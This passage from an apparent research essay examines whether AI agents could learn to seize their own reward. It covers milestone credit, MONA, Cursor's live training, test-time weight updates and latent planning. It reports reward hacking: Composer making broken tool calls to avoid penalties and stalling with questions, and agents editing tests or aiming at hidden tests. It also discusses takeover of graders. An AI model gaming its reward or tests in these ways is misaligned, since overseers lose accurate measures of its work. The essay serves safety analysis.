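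Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of credit in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. Their method, BEACON, splits each attempt into segments at milestones that software can detect, such as picking up an object in a simulated kitchen. An action gets more credit the fewer steps it is from the next milestone. With their decay factor of 0.95, an action ten steps before the milestone gets about 60% of the full amount. BEACON then compares each segment only with segments from other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a later mistake doesn't count against good early work.

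On household tasks that need more than seven actions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 92.9% of the time when trained with BEACON and 53.5% when trained with a standard algorithm that rewards only the outcome. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the standard algorithm's poor results. In 39% to 47% of the attempts, the model reached at least one milestone but got no reward because it failed the task. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of the actions that the model repeated in identical situations had been rewarded in some attempts and penalized in others, depending on what happened afterwards.

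BEACON's segment credit extends only to the next milestone. But the method adds a second term with equal weight, which compares the outcomes of whole attempts and gives every action in an attempt the same credit. An action that raised the final score by corrupting the grader would still get credit through this term. Dropping this term would shorten the horizon but also remove the reward for completing the task.

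Partial rewards may lengthen horizons indirectly by making very long episodes easier to train on. Such episodes are hard to train on mainly because a single final score provides so little information to learn from. A developer that could otherwise train only on day-long tasks might use partial rewards to train on month-long ones. If it kept a reward term for the final outcome, its agents would then have a month-long optimization horizon. Shah's limit of a week or a month may depend on how hard it is now to train on long episodes.

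### MONA

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method from 2025, shortens the horizon on purpose. The model may take many steps, but training credits each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the future:

credit for step *t* = immediate reward at *t* + overseer's approval of *t*

The formula omits the rewards that actually arrive later. Foresight has to come from the overseer, who approves a step because it seems likely to lead to a good outcome.

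In the worked example, the first step of a seizure earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who understood it would not approve. An honest step earns a reward of 0.8 and the overseer's approval. Honest work therefore gets more credit at every step, whether the episode lasts 90 steps or 90 million. Progressive point matching lacks this property because its total still depends on the outcome of the whole attempt.

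MONA limits the model to learning strategies whose value the overseer recognizes in advance. Ordinary RL strengthens an odd-looking step that proves crucial 200 steps later, even if the overseer wouldn't have seen its value at the time. Developers use RL partly because it finds solutions that people wouldn't have thought of, so adopting MONA would make their models somewhat less capable. If the overseer waited to see the results before approving a step, developers would regain that capability but lose MONA's protection, because later results would again determine the credit for earlier steps.

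To keep more of the benefit, Mallen suggests that a developer could use MONA to train a model that cares only about the return on its current action, then set the approval term to zero on real tasks and give one reward at the end. The actions would then work together toward a good result, and the model would be as useful as an ordinary reward-seeker, but a takeover would still require many actions to collude. Mallen doesn't find this very reassuring, because he thinks the arguments that collusion would be difficult are fragile.

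The protection also depends on what the developer treats as a step. If a step is one command, the overseer can probably tell what it does. But if a step is a day's work by a group of agents, training still rewards the agents for everything they achieve that day, and the overseer has to judge the day's work from its results.

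## Do agents keep learning from reward after deployment?

An agent would have no live reward to capture if its developer stopped scoring it at release, even if it had trained on month-long episodes. Most leading agents are in this position. Their weights stay fixed while people use them, and they keep what they learn on a job only as text. Cursor is a well-documented exception, because it trains two of its models on how users respond and can release new versions within hours. Researchers have also built models whose weights change as they work, but the main examples learn from errors in predicting text, so they have no reward to control.

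### What can change after release

Deployed agents differ in what changes as they work, and in how quickly it changes.

| Arrangement | What changes | How fast | Can the agent's actions affect a reward that changes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights with a context window | The text the model can see | With every token | Only until the conversation ends, if the text includes a score |
| Frozen weights with written memory | Notes the agent can look up later | After each job | Yes, through the notes, if they record feedback |
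| Periodic retraining on usage data | The weights of the next version | Hours to months | Yes, if training treats users' responses as reward |
| Updates to the weights during use | The weights of the copy in use | As often as every thousand tokens | Yes if the updates follow a score, no if they follow prediction error |

A context window is the text that a model can read at one time. If a coding agent's program fails a test, the error message enters the window and the agent may do better on its next attempt. This is called in-context learning, and it ends with the conversation because nothing users do changes the model's weights. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. An agent that can see a running score may still have a reason to raise it, but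 only until the conversation ends.

Agents can keep lessons after a conversation ends by writing them down. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent whose system turns the feedback on each task into short written insights, stores them, and retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks. When the feedback was only whether each attempt had succeeded, the agent's success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. With corrections after each task, it was 2.6 times as high, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the comparison agent had never solved.

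Here an agent's actions do affect feedback that changes its later behavior. Suppose an agent passes a task by editing the test file. The system might store the note "editing the test file works", and any copy that retrieved the note could repeat the trick. But an engineer could read the note and delete it, whereas a habit stored in billions of weights is hard to find and remove. The note also describes only how to pass, so an agent that wanted passing verdicts for their own sake would have to get that desire from earlier training.

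### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor's Tab model predicts the next edit a programmer will make and offers to make it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on these responses, which come from more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

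0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when *p* is above 25%. At 40%, a suggestion earns 0.15 on average. At 10%, it loses 0.15, and the model does better by staying silent. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and the chance that it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method's formula holds only for suggestions that the current version of the model made, so Cursor releases each new version to users before it takes the next training step. In September 2025, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain in acceptance rate came from withholding suggestions that they would have rejected.

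Tab's reward is live, but its optimization horizon is very short. Jain gives the objective as the average of *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward for suggestion *a* when the user's code is in state *s*, and treats the mix of states as fixed. Accepted suggestions change the code that the model sees next, but the formula gives the model no credit for that, or for making users more willing to accept its later suggestions. This objective therefore encourages the model to make each suggestion acceptable, without giving it a reason to cultivate its users over weeks.

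In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent, which can edit many files and run commands. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle works as follows:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
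4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

The whole process takes about five hours. In a randomized comparison on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. This is unusually fast periodic retraining. Every copy of Composer runs with frozen weights between releases, so no copy learns from its own user during a conversation.

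Cursor disclosed two cases of reward hacking in this loop. Composer works by calling tools, such as a program that reads a file, and the training system originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making an invalid call on tasks that it would probably fail. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0, an honest attempt with probability *p* of success has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, so an invalid call scores better whenever *p* is less than half. Tab also gets zero for staying silent, but there the effect is to teach it not to interrupt people. Cursor fixed Composer's problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

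The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often right, but the reward never discouraged asking too often, and the share of interactions with edits kept falling. Cursor noticed this by monitoring the model's behavior and changed the reward.

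Like the piece of paper in Cohen's magic-box example, the broken tool call made what the training system recorded differ from what the user thought of the work, and the model's behavior followed the record. But Composer did not have to form a theory of its reward or plan a test of it. With billions of tokens in each cycle, even a rare trick will turn up by chance, and RL will then strengthen it. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and made the broken calls deliberately, but Turner's account of RL explains the same facts without assuming either.

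Both cases are reward hacking, and neither comes close to seizure. Cursor's engineers changed the reward each time, which an agent that controlled its own reward would have prevented. But the cases show that live reward gives a model many chances to find out where its score comes from. Jackson and colleagues warn that the model could exploit any part of the system that collects data and turns it into rewards.

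They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nobody objects. Real users complain when a trick spoils their work, and the company can treat the complaint as a bug report. This argument is good for failures that users notice but weaker for subtler ones, since few programmers would complain about one extra question. Live feedback also makes people part of the reward process, the situation that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* singled out in 2016. A model could get fewer dissatisfied replies by doing better work or by making its mistakes harder to see, and both might earn the same reward.

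Cursor's Composer now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. As agents take on longer jobs in the background, Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in every few hours or less often, and to judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cursor is adapting its training to this less frequent but clearer feedback. That would combine live reward with a longer optimization horizon, although a few hours is still far below the week or month that Shah considers the likely limit for training episodes.

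Jain presents Cursor's approach as unusual, writing in 2025 that most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labelers and release a new model every few months. But the approach isn't confined to weak models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as rivaling Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding, although Cursor's published live-training results are for Composer 1.5. Other developers could also copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* offers open-source software that trains a coding assistant on whether users accept or reject its completions, then deploys the new model only if its acceptance rate beats the old one's.

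### Changing the weights by predicting text

Some research methods go further than Cursor and change a model's weights while it is working. Whether this matters for reward seizure depends on what drives the changes. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) develops a form of test-time training that updates the weights using only prediction error.

Their aim was to make long documents cheaper to process. An ordinary language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the cost per token rises as the text gets longer. Their model looks directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. It compresses what came earlier into its weights through a cycle that repeats every 1,000 tokens:

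1. The model predicts each token in the batch from the tokens before it.
2. Each prediction gets a loss of −log P(actual token), which is large when the model thought the actual token unlikely.
3. A small adjustment to the weights lowers the average loss, and the model reads on with the new weights.

In symbols, the update after batch *i* is

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the loss over batch *i*)

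where *W* is the set of weights and η controls the size of the adjustment. A document of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. Suppose it mentions a fictional town, Zorbin Vale. The model has never seen the name and at first gives "Vale" almost no chance of following "Zorbin". After an update on that passage, it gives "Vale" a higher chance the next time "Zorbin" appears, even if the first mention has long since passed out of its 8,000-token view.

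In a small test, these updates hardly helped a model with ordinary pretraining, because that pretraining had prepared it to predict well without them. Tandon and colleagues therefore included the updates in pretraining. They let the model update itself as it read each training text, as it would in use, and then adjusted its starting weights so that it would predict well after the updates. Their 3-billion-parameter models benefited as much from longer texts as a model that looks back at every token, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens.

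Neither stage involves a reward. Updates during use reduce the model's prediction errors on the text it is reading, and the practice stage reduces its errors on existing training texts. As in ordinary pretraining, the model gets credit in the practice stage for helping with later predictions but not for changing what the later words will be.

The model also updates its weights on text it writes, each time that text fills a batch. Each update makes the model more likely to produce similar text, whether or not the text did any good, so there is still no score for the agent to control. But if a developer went on to train such a model with RL, training would favor any self-updates that happened to lead to high scores.

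Google's Nested Learning addresses a different problem, which is how to add new knowledge without losing old knowledge. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, replace one of the standard components of a language model with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. For example, one block might update every 10 tokens, another every 100 and a third every 1,000. A block that updates every *C* tokens adds up the corrections from that stretch of text and applies them together:

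θ ← θ − (sum of η × gradient over the last *C* tokens)

A block's weights, θ, stay the same between updates. Over 1,000 tokens, the fast block changes 100 times, the middle one 10 times and the slow one once. If the fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold it, and further training can pass it back to the fast block. An ordinary language model is the special case with one block whose weights never update during use.

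Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope on this plan and present it as a proof of concept. It predicted text better than a standard model of the same type. In three tests that required learning new categories of text one after another, an ordinary model with the added blocks was more accurate than the other continual-learning methods they tried. These models are small, and the results don't establish that the method would work at the size of a frontier system.

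In Nested Learning's language experiments, the blocks learn by predicting the next token, so there is no reward for the model to seize. But the update rule works with any objective, and a developer could choose reward. Nested Learning changes where a model stores what it learns and how long it keeps it, but does not determine what the model learns to pursue. Some researchers argue that open-ended learning requires a system to select what it learns according to a goal. If they are right, developers may eventually want to add a reward to methods like this one.

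Whether weight changes persist also matters. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a kind of in-context learning because the knowledge disappears once the text that produced it is gone. Weights that change this way act as short-term memory. An agent that reset to its original weights after every document would have no more opportunity to make lasting changes to itself than an agent with an ordinary context window.

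### Changing the weights by reward, one problem at a time

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a system that runs RL on a single scientific or programming problem. The model proposes solutions, their scores serve as the reward for updating its weights, and the updated model proposes more. In one contest to write fast code for graphics processors, the system went through 50 training steps. It set new records on almost all of the problems its developers tried, and some of its graphics processor code ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars.

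Of the methods described here, this one lets reward change a system's weights most directly while the system does its intended job. A program that fooled the timer in the speed contest would earn a high reward, and the next update would make similar programs more likely. This is the same danger as in ordinary RL, but it occurs during use. The developers, however, want one excellent solution and do not need the model to carry anything over to other problems. Controlling the timer after the run ended would bring the model nothing. An agent would have a reason to keep control of a scoring process only if its reward continued across many tasks.

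The price also limits how widely developers can use the method. A few hundred dollars is little to pay for a new mathematical result but far too much for a routine email. If the cost falls, developers could use the method on ordinary hard tasks, and many agents would each learn briefly from reward while in use.

### Pachocki's doubts and Google's case

In an April 2026 podcast interview, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki questioned the enthusiasm for continual learning. The host told him that new labs were starting up and people had left OpenAI to work on it, and that many of them believed RL alone would fall short or scale very inefficiently. Pachocki said he was "a little bit confused" by the enthusiasm. He argued that the early excitement about GPT models came from their ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which he considers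 continual learning already, and that one purpose of RL is to teach models to do this more efficiently.

He called continual learning "really the thing that we're building" and said that reaching it would take more ideas as well as more scale, but he disputed the claim that the leading laboratories are neglecting it. His advice to companies that want to train a model on their own data was that RL can be efficient, but learning in context needs much less data. He wasn't sure that copying today's training pipeline would be right for them.

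Part of the disagreement is over what counts as continual learning. Pachocki includes learning from a prompt. Behrouz and Mirrokni, of Google Research, use a narrower definition, under which a model's parameters must change from experience in use. They say current models know only what is in the text they are given and what they learned in pretraining, and they propose Nested Learning as a way toward the human ability to keep acquiring skills. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Pachocki's laboratory has spent heavily on pretraining and RL and the Google researchers were introducing an alternative.

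Pachocki's position raises a concern about reward seizure, because if RL trains a model to learn quickly from its context, it also trains the model to work out from a few attempts what earns a good result. Cohen's video-game example involves this skill, and a model with frozen weights could use it on any score that appears in its context. Freezing the weights prevents a deployment from permanently changing the model, but the model could still learn about reward during a long job.

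### Why developers keep the weights frozen

Continually updating a model on new data tends to make it worse at what it already knew, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues trace one cause to the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights. Many optimizers use a running average of recent changes, called momentum, to set the next one. If each step keeps 90% of the old average, then after 50 steps on a new task only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the average from the old task remains. The optimizer has almost no record of which changes would damage the old skill. Tandon and colleagues guard against forgetting by giving each block that updates during use a second layer that never changes, which preserves what the model learned in pretraining.

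Serving costs are a second obstacle. A company can use one copy of a frozen model for many users at once. If the model learned separately from each user, the company would have to store and load a different set of changes for every one. If 1% of a trillion-parameter model changed for each user, the changes would take up 10 gigabytes per user at one byte per parameter, or 10 million gigabytes for a million users. Updates that last only for one conversation are easier to manage, and the speed gain that Tandon and colleagues report shows that they can even lower the cost of processing long texts.

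An individual user also provides very little reward to learn from. Cursor's live objective is so noisy that training needs large batches, and the company uses billions of tokens in each cycle. An agent working for one person might get only a few dozen pass-or-fail verdicts a day, each carrying at most one bit of information by Ord's estimate. Written feedback contains much more information, but an agent can use it by keeping notes instead of training on reward.

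Safety testing gives developers another reason to delay weight updates. A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, and *Learning on the Job* says each weight update brings a new evaluation and safety cycle. At one release every five hours, Cursor could put out as many as 28 versions of Composer in the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident. Cursor does test each version, but its published account describes a check for significant regressions, which might miss a gradual change in the model's goals. Testing for such a change takes a lot of compute. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint to measure how strongly it favored its grader. Repeating this for every five-hour release would mean training more than 170 copies a day.

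The problem is worse when each copy changes on its own, because no test before release covers the weights that a user will eventually have. A developer could test the starting weights and the update rule together by running copies on many long texts and then examining their behavior. This is feasible if the changes vanish at the end of a conversation, but much harder if they build up over months in ways that depend on each user. Keeping the changes small would help, and Behrouz and colleagues note that a learning rate near zero keeps their blocks close to their original state. However, a small change in weights can still produce a large change in behavior.

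Written memory avoids most of these problems. It leaves old skills intact, lets many users share one set of weights, and keeps the lessons in a form that people can inspect. Safety tests can still miss problems, since a model that behaved well with empty notes could behave differently after months of accumulating them. As a compromise, developers who want more than notes can provide could retrain the model at short intervals. Every user gets the same weights, feedback from many people goes into each update, and the company can test a version before releasing it. Cursor accepts a live reward to get these advantages, and its plans for longer feedback loops would give that reward greater reach.

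## Do frontier agents plan explicitly, and toward what?

Cohen's agent takes over its camera because it predicts the result of each course of action, estimates the reward that result would bring, and picks the course with the highest estimate. Some game-playing systems plan this way, and an agent with frozen weights could do so within a single job. Language-model agents also plan, mostly in writing, but they usually have no component that predicts reward, so it is harder to tell what they are planning toward.

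### One planning step in MuZero

MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without knowing their rules in advance. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned functions. The first turns recent observations, such as the last 32 screens of an Atari game, into an internal state. The second takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next state. The third takes a state and predicts which actions are promising and the state's value, which is the discounted reward the program can expect from there on.

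Before each move, MuZero runs a series of simulations with these functions. Suppose it must choose between left and right in a maze game and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

1. The first simulation tries left. The predicted reward is 1 and the value of the next state is 2, so the estimated return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.
2. The second tries right. The predicted reward is 0 but the next state's value is 4, so the estimated return is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.
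3. The third goes to whichever action has the higher search score, which is approximately

*Q* + 1.25 × *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

Here *Q* is the action's average return so far, rescaled so that the worst estimate is 0 and the best is 1. *P* is the probability that the third function assigned to the action at the start. The second term is a bonus for promising actions that the search has rarely tried. If *P* is 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, left scores 0 + 0.53 and right scores 1 + 0.35, so the search follows right again and goes one step further.

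That step brings no reward, and the state after it has a value of only 1, perhaps because a ghost is waiting there. This simulation's return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The average for going right falls to (3.6 + 0.81) / 2, or about 2.2, which is below the 2.8 for going left, so the next simulation goes left. MuZero runs 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in board games, then favors the action the search visited most.

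Every comparison in this procedure depends on predicted reward. Training adjusts the reward predictions to match the rewards the program actually received, and nothing requires the internal state to match the real screen or board. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this a value-equivalent model, because it only has to predict what matters for planning. In Cohen's terms, MuZero learns the camera model. If MuZero found a sequence of moves in training that corrupted the score, like the Super Mario bug that Everitt and colleagues describe, its model would learn to predict the resulting high score and its search would favor those moves.

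However, MuZero can't plan anything that its model doesn't cover. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. A model of chess positions doesn't represent the computer that records the result or the people who could switch it off, so no amount of search would produce a plan to control them.

Search was also less important in Atari than in Go. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 100 times more search time than it had in training. In Atari, improvement stopped at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which means it chose actions directly from its network without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training, the network's immediate choices already reflected the benefits of search.

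### Dreamer 4 and practice in imagination

The textbook lists EfficientZero, Gumbel MuZero, Sampled MuZero and Stochastic MuZero as successors to MuZero. *OptionZero* (2025) adds planning with learned options, behaviors that last for several actions, so one step of the search can reach further ahead.

The Dreamer agents use a learned model mainly for practice. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. It first learned a world model, which predicts the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, such as the reward for obtaining a certain item. Finally, RL improved the agent's choices using play that the world model generated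 and the reward predictor scored.

Dreamer 4 uses its reward predictor only in training. When the agent plays the real game, it chooses each action directly, without first comparing imagined futures. An agent trained by RL against a predictor can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, so Hafner and colleagues penalized the agent for drifting too far from the behavior it had learned by imitation. To keep imagined outcomes from becoming too optimistic, they trained the world model on ordinary play, without the extra share of successful sequences they used elsewhere.

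Dreamer 4 optimizes over a short horizon. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per action and takes 20 actions a second, so a reward 11.5 seconds away counts for half its value and one a minute away counts for less than 3%. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to collect a diamond. Dreamer 4's developers supplied the long-range plan as a fixed sequence of prompts, each naming an intermediate goal, and the agent learned to carry out the steps.

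Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent built on Gemma 3, Google's open model for text and images, to imitate the same players. Across 1,000 hour-long games, the Gemma agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% and Dreamer 4 in 29%. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of games. RL accounts for some of the difference, since the Gemma agent was trained without it. But an agent that used Dreamer 4's world model and learned only by imitation also beat the Gemma agent, so the world model helped even without practice in imagination.

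This comparison is fair for fast control of a game from its screen, a task that favors a model trained to predict video, but it is weak evidence about programming or office work. The Gemma agent also chose mouse and keyboard actions directly, without the long written reasoning that frontier language-model agents rely on.

### Two billion dollars for world models and RL

In 2026, investors put more than $2 billion into two new laboratories that want to build agents of this general kind. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded one of them, AMI Labs, in Paris. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) quotes LeCun's view that language models "can't truly reason or plan, because they lack a model of the world". In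 July he still called them a dead end, Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

AMI wants models that predict how a situation will develop and ignore irrelevant detail. IO+ gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs to predict where a bouncing ball will go but not what its surface looks like. An agent with such a model could predict the outcomes of its actions and plan a sequence of them to complete a task.

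This kind of planner still needs a way to rank outcomes, but it doesn't have to predict reward. A developer could give a warehouse robot a picture of tidy shelves and have it choose the actions whose predicted result looks most like the picture, with no grader involved. Cohen's problem could still arise, because the robot could also get a match by holding the picture in front of its camera.

AMI had no product or research result of its own when it raised the money, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, an image-understanding model. It reportedly performed about as well as the best models of a slightly larger size while needing roughly a third of the decoding steps. That result is about efficiency, and VL-JEPA isn't an agent that plans. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six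 months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds, so the label is a poor guide to how a system works.

David Silver, a central figure in AlphaGo and MuZero, left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* reports that it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Silver plans to build "superlearners", agents that learn by trial and error in simulated environments instead of from human text, which he compares to fossil fuel. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* reports that world models are central to this plan and that the agents would keep adapting to their environment for months or years.

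As proposed, this design is closer to the agent in the 2022 argument than any system described so far. RL would shape nearly all of its behavior, it would plan using a model of its actions' consequences, and it would keep learning while in use. The company also has the money to attempt this at scale. By Epoch AI's estimate of RL costs, $1.1 billion could pay for RL as large as the biggest training runs of early 2025.

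Ineffable has since been hiring people and securing computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported a deal to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September, Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported hires from DeepMind and elsewhere. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, helped create the value prediction network, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero. Another, Lasse Espeholt, led the work on IMPALA, which learned Atari games without a model to plan in. The team could therefore build agents with or without explicit planning. Dreamer 4 remains the better guide to what the approach can do because its developers measured it, whereas the deal and the hires are only signs of intention.

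### How language-model agents plan

Language-model agents plan in several ways, which developers often combine.

| Arrangement | What it compares | Does a component estimate reward? | What the plan aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero's search | Imagined sequences of moves | Yes, before every move | Predicted reward |
| Dreamer 4 | Imagined play, in training only | Yes, in training | Predicted reward on the current goal |
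| Written reasoning | Options that the model describes | No, though the model may guess what its grader wants | Usually the stated task |
| A plan kept in a file | Often nothing, since the file holds one plan | No | The task as the agent wrote it down |
| Many attempts and a checker | Finished attempts | Yes, the checker does so from outside the model | Whatever the checker scores highly |
| A team of sub-agents | Reports from the sub-agents | No, though a lead agent judges the reports | The lead agent's version of the task |

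Written reasoning can be explicit planning, in which a model compares courses of action by their predicted results. For example, before changing a program, a model may write that it could patch one function or rewrite the whole module, predict that a rewrite would break another feature, and choose the patch. Here it judges the options against the user's request, and nothing in the system produces a number for it to maximize. A model running in the same software could instead write that the patch is better because the hidden tests probably cover only that function, and it would then be planning toward a predicted score.

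An agent that works for hours often writes its plan to a file, marks off steps as it completes them, and rereads the file when the start of the conversation no longer fits in its context window. The file contains no estimate of reward, but it can change the agent's aim. For example, a user may ask the agent to fix a bug, and the agent may write down "make the tests pass". If the tests are incomplete, an agent that follows the file hours later could make them pass without fixing the bug.

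Using a checker to choose among many attempts brings in a reward estimate from outside. Suppose that 5% of a coding agent's attempts contain a trick that the checker scores above any honest solution. The chance that the system picks a trick from *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 5% for one attempt, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. No model in the system has to aim at a high score for this to happen, because the selection does it. This resembles MuZero's search, with real attempts in place of imagined ones. Unless the developer later trains on the winners, though, the model gets no credit for them and learns nothing lasting from the checker.

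When a lead agent uses sub-agents, it divides the work among other copies of a model and acts as a kind of grader of what they return. Each sub-agent aims at the instruction it received and may never see the user's request. A sub-agent could make its report more acceptable to the lead agent by leaving out problems, just as Composer's training gave it a reason to put off risky edits.

### Look-ahead inside the model

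A model may also plan without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define this as latent planning, with two requirements. The first is forward planning, in which the model's internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

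The best-known example comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Researchers found that internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". When they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, the new line ended in the added word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined.

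Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest usually got "an" right, and it had features for "accountant" that caused the choice. Switching those features off made it worse at writing "an", and strengthening them in failed attempts often corrected the error.

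Rhyming couplets were much harder. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of its couplets with a proper rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen then intervened at the end of the first line, replacing the features for the original rhyme with features for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the rhyme fit it no better than the original words had. The models planned forward but not backward, except in a few short phrases such as "in the night".

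Other researchers disagree about how common this is:

- *What's the plan* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.
- *Where's the Plan* (2026) trained probes to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity, and found the information concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break. At the line break, it appeared only in larger models.
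- *Planning or Improvisation* (2026) pushed small models toward a different rhyme at the line break and found no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 lines. The same push worked when the model was about to write the rhyming word, so these models seem to choose the rhyme at the last moment.

The probe results are the weakest of this evidence for planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the next several outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and that a probe may find information the model never uses. The failure to find planning is also inconclusive. *Planning or Improvisation* tested models up to about 2.6 billion parameters and says its tools may miss a plan stored in a more spread-out form, so it describes planning as "not recovered" instead of refuted. Results for small models conflict, but most of the evidence indicates that look-ahead increases with model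 size.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained with RL may face more pressure to plan. Under teacher forcing, a model that predicts "a" before "accountant" is given the correct "an" anyway, whereas in RL it has to continue from its own mistake. This pressure would not depend on anyone adding a planning component. The study did not compare models with more and less RL, so the idea is untested.

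The clearest example of latent planning also spans only one line of verse, while taking control of a grader would take many steps while people respond to them. Current methods work best when researchers already know which word the plan leads to. Hanna and Ameisen note that looking for a hidden goal would mean tracing backward from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and that few researchers have tried this. Anthropic has found a set of internal patterns in Claude, which it calls the J-space, that carries much of the model's silent reasoning. When researchers blocked it, Claude lost its more complex reasoning abilities but still held ordinary conversations, so most of what it does evidently doesn't depend on this kind of deliberation.

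### Planning toward a grader without a reward predictor

A system can plan toward reward without a reward predictor, so the absence of one isn't reassuring. RL can teach a model what graders like, and the model can then use that knowledge in ordinary reasoning. MuZero's strong play without search shows that training can build the results of planning into immediate responses. Among language models, o3's late checkpoint and the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted on beliefs about their graders without any component that predicted reward.

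Researchers have also seen such knowledge at work inside a model that its developers had deliberately trained to please the known biases of reward models, which act as graders in much RL. Features for these biases were active in every conversation with a user. When researchers suppressed them, the chance that the model would follow a poem with a rhyme about having written it fell from about 48% to 12%, although training had never directly rewarded that habit. In contrast, its habit of recommending chocolate, which training did reward, came mostly from a fixed association with recipes. The model thus acted partly on a representation of its grader and partly on habits learned from the grader's rewards. Because its developers intended this behavior, the result shows only that a model can work this way.

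I think this reply succeeds against anyone who would call language-model agents safe because they lack MuZero's parts.

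## Why do some researchers expect long-horizon reward maximizers?

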